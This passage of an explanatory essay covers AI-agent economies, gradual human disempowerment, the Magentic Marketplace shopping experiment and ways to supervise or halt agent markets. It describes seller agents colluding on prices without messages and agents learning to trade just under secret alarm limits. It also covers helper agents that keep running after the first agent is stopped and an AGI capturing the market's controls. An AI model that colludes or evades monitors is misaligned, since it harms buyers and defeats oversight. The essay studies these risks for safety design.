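The hardest problem is what Tomašev and colleagues call *leakage*. The market is valuable only if agents can affect the outside world, but every channel they use to do so is also a possible route for harm. They propose that people approve outgoing actions, but admit that the volume could make this impossible. If 1,000 agents each take 100 such actions a day and each check takes two minutes, checking them all would take more than 400 people working eight hours a day.

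Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay more for certified agents, but they acknowledge that the risks of a complex task cannot always be estimated in advance. Many of the measures they propose still need development.

### How people could lose control by trading

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies have served people reasonably well because they depended on people. Wages have made up about 60 percent of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent. People earn money by working, and their spending influences what producers make. If machines do the work, people could lose both their income and their influence over production.

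Competition could bring this about without fraud or force, through choices that each make sense to the person making them. A company whose managers approve every decision may lose customers to a rival that lets AI decide in seconds. Investors will prefer the rival, and young people will have less reason to train for jobs that AI may soon take over.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. To see how the first could lead to the second, suppose people start with 90 units of yearly income and machines with 10, and people's income grows by 2 percent a year while the machines' grows by 20 percent.

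| Year | People's income | Machines' income | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 110 | 62 | 64% |
| 20 | 134 | 383 | 26% |
| 30 | 163 | 2,374 | 6% |

After 20 years, people earn almost 50 percent more than at the start, but they control only about a quarter of all spending. If the supply of land is fixed and both groups spend the same fraction of their income on it, people's share of the land also falls from 90 percent to 26 percent. This leaves them less room to live or grow food, even though nobody has taken anything from them by force.

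Wages could look encouraging at first. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, they rise and then collapse before machines can do every task.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The result in the table depends heavily on that assumption. If the machines' growth also fell to 2 percent after year 10, people would keep 64 percent of the income indefinitely. But an interruption would have to come early enough to leave people a large share, and competition gives each company a reason to prevent one.

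Governments could tax the machines' income and give it to people. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could then lose influence over the government. A state has a reason to listen to its citizens when it depends on their taxes. If AI profits funded it instead, it might be able to ignore them, as some oil-rich states can. Kulveit and colleagues don't think anyone has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

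### Who pays and who owns

In Miller and Drexler's basic market, the user pays every cost, so people decide what is worth doing. But *Markets and Computation* also describes how programs could detect a hardware shortage, lease space and buy more machines as an investment. It adds that once programs can judge success for themselves, they could hire people to serve the programs' needs.

People are the final payers only while programs cannot save money and spend it on their own goals. A program that reinvests its profits to serve customers better still depends on those customers, but one with enough savings to cover its costs for years can keep running without serving them until the money runs out.

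A law could require every agent's profits to go to a human owner or a company. Tomašev and colleagues prepare for this by tying each agent's identity, and that of any agent it helps create, to a verified legal owner. The machines' 383 units in the table would then belong to people, but might belong to very few. If 1 percent of the population owned all the agents, the other 99 percent would get only a share of the 134 units of ordinary income, which they would split with the owners.

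Ownership also doesn't guarantee control. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labor to become too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee closely. An owner who approves every recommendation unread has given up the decisions, even if they still receive all the profits. If agents that cover their own expenses become common, they could take both the profits and the decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that could show whether this is happening: AI's share of economic output, tracked separately from the shares of labor and capital; the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI; and how much money AI spends without supervision. If AI's share of output rose while the other two stayed low, people would still be directing the market. If all three rose, voluntary trade would not have been enough to keep people in charge.

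### Collusion without a conspiracy

Even if people are still the ones paying, sellers could cooperate to charge them more. Suppose two agents sell the same service at a cost of 4 per request. Buyers make 100 requests a day, choose the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices are equal. Competition would keep the price near 5, so each seller would make a profit of about 50 a day. If both charged 9, each would make 250.

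Either seller could cut its price to 8, win all 100 requests and earn 400 on the first day. If the other then drops to 5 and the first matches it, each earns 50 a day from then on. After two days, the seller that cut its price first has 450, but it would have had 500 if both had stayed at 9. Both therefore do better by keeping that price, which they can do without exchanging messages.

The same logic sustains cooperation between TIT FOR TAT players, but here the sellers cooperate at the buyers' expense. Speed makes the problem worse, because if a rival can respond within a minute, a price cut brings only one minute of extra sales.

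Tomašev and colleagues report that economists have found pricing algorithms can learn to do this by observing the market. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) also cites earlier studies in which pairs of AI agents colluded. These results favor active supervision over relying on secure property and free trade, because the sellers steal nothing and break no promise. The results don't show how often collusion would survive in an open market, where a third seller could enter at a price of 6.

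Tomašev and colleagues would search the record of trades for signs of collusion and confiscate the deposits of agents found guilty. But competitive markets also produce equal prices. An investigator who sees two sellers charging 9 has to find out whether their costs are 4 or 8.50, and encapsulation hides those costs unless the sellers agree to an inspection.

Capable agents can also learn a rule's limits and stay just below them. If an alarm sounds at 1,000 trades a minute, an agent can make 990. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore keep some limits secret and change them. Honest agents would then find it harder to plan, because they would not know exactly which behavior might get them suspended.

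Another difficulty is that some agents are more capable than others. Tomašev and colleagues describe preliminary studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. Someone who can afford a better agent could earn more with it and then buy an even better one. But they also cite a traffic-control study in which decentralized competition was essential for the best overall result. That finding favors dispersed control, though vehicles sharing roads are a much simpler case than companies competing for money.

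### An experiment with AI shoppers

The Magentic Marketplace experiment tested whether AI agents can trade well on behalf of people. Bansal and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which some agents represented customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The customers' agents could search for businesses, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

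Each customer wanted one to three items, plus one or two features such as parking or live music. A purchase that missed any requirement was worth nothing. The customer's benefit was

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *P* is the price, *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and *V* is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs 20 on average, *V* is 40. An agent that finds a suitable restaurant charging 18 gains 22 for its customer. If the restaurant turns out to have no parking, the customer loses 18.

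Bansal and colleagues ran each test five times and compared the agents with simple rules. When agents had to write their own searches, the leading commercial models did better than a rule that chose the cheapest business with the right items without knowing its other features. When agents were given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. This supports Miller and Drexler's expectation that programs could find each other, exchange details and make useful trades without a central planner.

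More choice made the results worse, though. In the larger restaurant market, Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100. The customers' total benefit fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate its ability. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted them all, but this didn't improve its customers' results.

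All the models also strongly favored the first offer they received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers. In a real market, restaurants would have reason to spend money on faster agents instead of better food. A market operator could reduce this bias by holding all offers for a minute and showing them together. This is an argument for designing markets deliberately, but the operator would also have great power, because whoever chooses the search results and the order of offers can decide which businesses survive.

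The experiment lacked some of the protections that Miller and Drexler relied on. Its basic actions did not include reviews or refunds, so a bad seller could not lose its reputation, and careless buyers did not go broke and leave the market. The customers and businesses were invented, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may compare offers more carefully.

The simulation by Bansal and colleagues couldn't test gradual disempowerment directly, because it made people the only customers and gave the agents no money to keep. It does show that people's wishes can get lost when they delegate decisions, even when every purchase is voluntary and each agent is told to get the most benefit for its customer. To find out whether income would gradually shift to machines, a simulation would have to let agents keep profits, invest them and buy from each other over many rounds. Even then,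 the result would depend heavily on the laws and growth rates that the designers chose.

### Stopping the market

Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of supervision because people react too slowly to stop a crash among fast agents. Programs would watch for fraud and unusual activity. Other programs could then freeze an account or a transaction while they gathered evidence, and people would decide the hardest cases.

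Tomašev and colleagues add *circuit breakers*, automatic rules that slow or stop trading when activity passes a limit. A mild one might raise fees for a few very active agents, while the strongest would pause everything that isn't essential.

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop the work it has started. If it hires three helpers, each of those hires three more, and this continues for four rounds in all, 120 helpers may still be running after the first agent has stopped. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to keep track of all delegated work. Capabilities could help. If all the helpers reach a database through one forwarding program, the owner can cut them off together, though they would keep any access they had obtained elsewhere.

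All this assumes the agents trade in a market with an operator. In an unplanned economy, each operator could stop only its own part, and agents could move to countries with weaker rules. Tomašev and colleagues think international agreements are needed to close such havens.

An operator that can freeze a malfunctioning agent can also freeze a competitor's. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could capture the central controls and turn them off or use them as weapons. They recommend several independent overseers with the authority to intervene. If any one of five could stop the market, an attacker would need to capture only one to shut it down. If three had to agree, an attacker would need to capture three, but it would also be harder to stop a crash that lasts only a few minutes.

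Stopping the market also becomes harder as people come to depend on it. A pause does little harm while agents mostly book hotels and compare prices. Once they manage food deliveries, hospital supplies and the power grid, much of their activity is essential, and a circuit breaker that exempts essential services would leave most of the market running.
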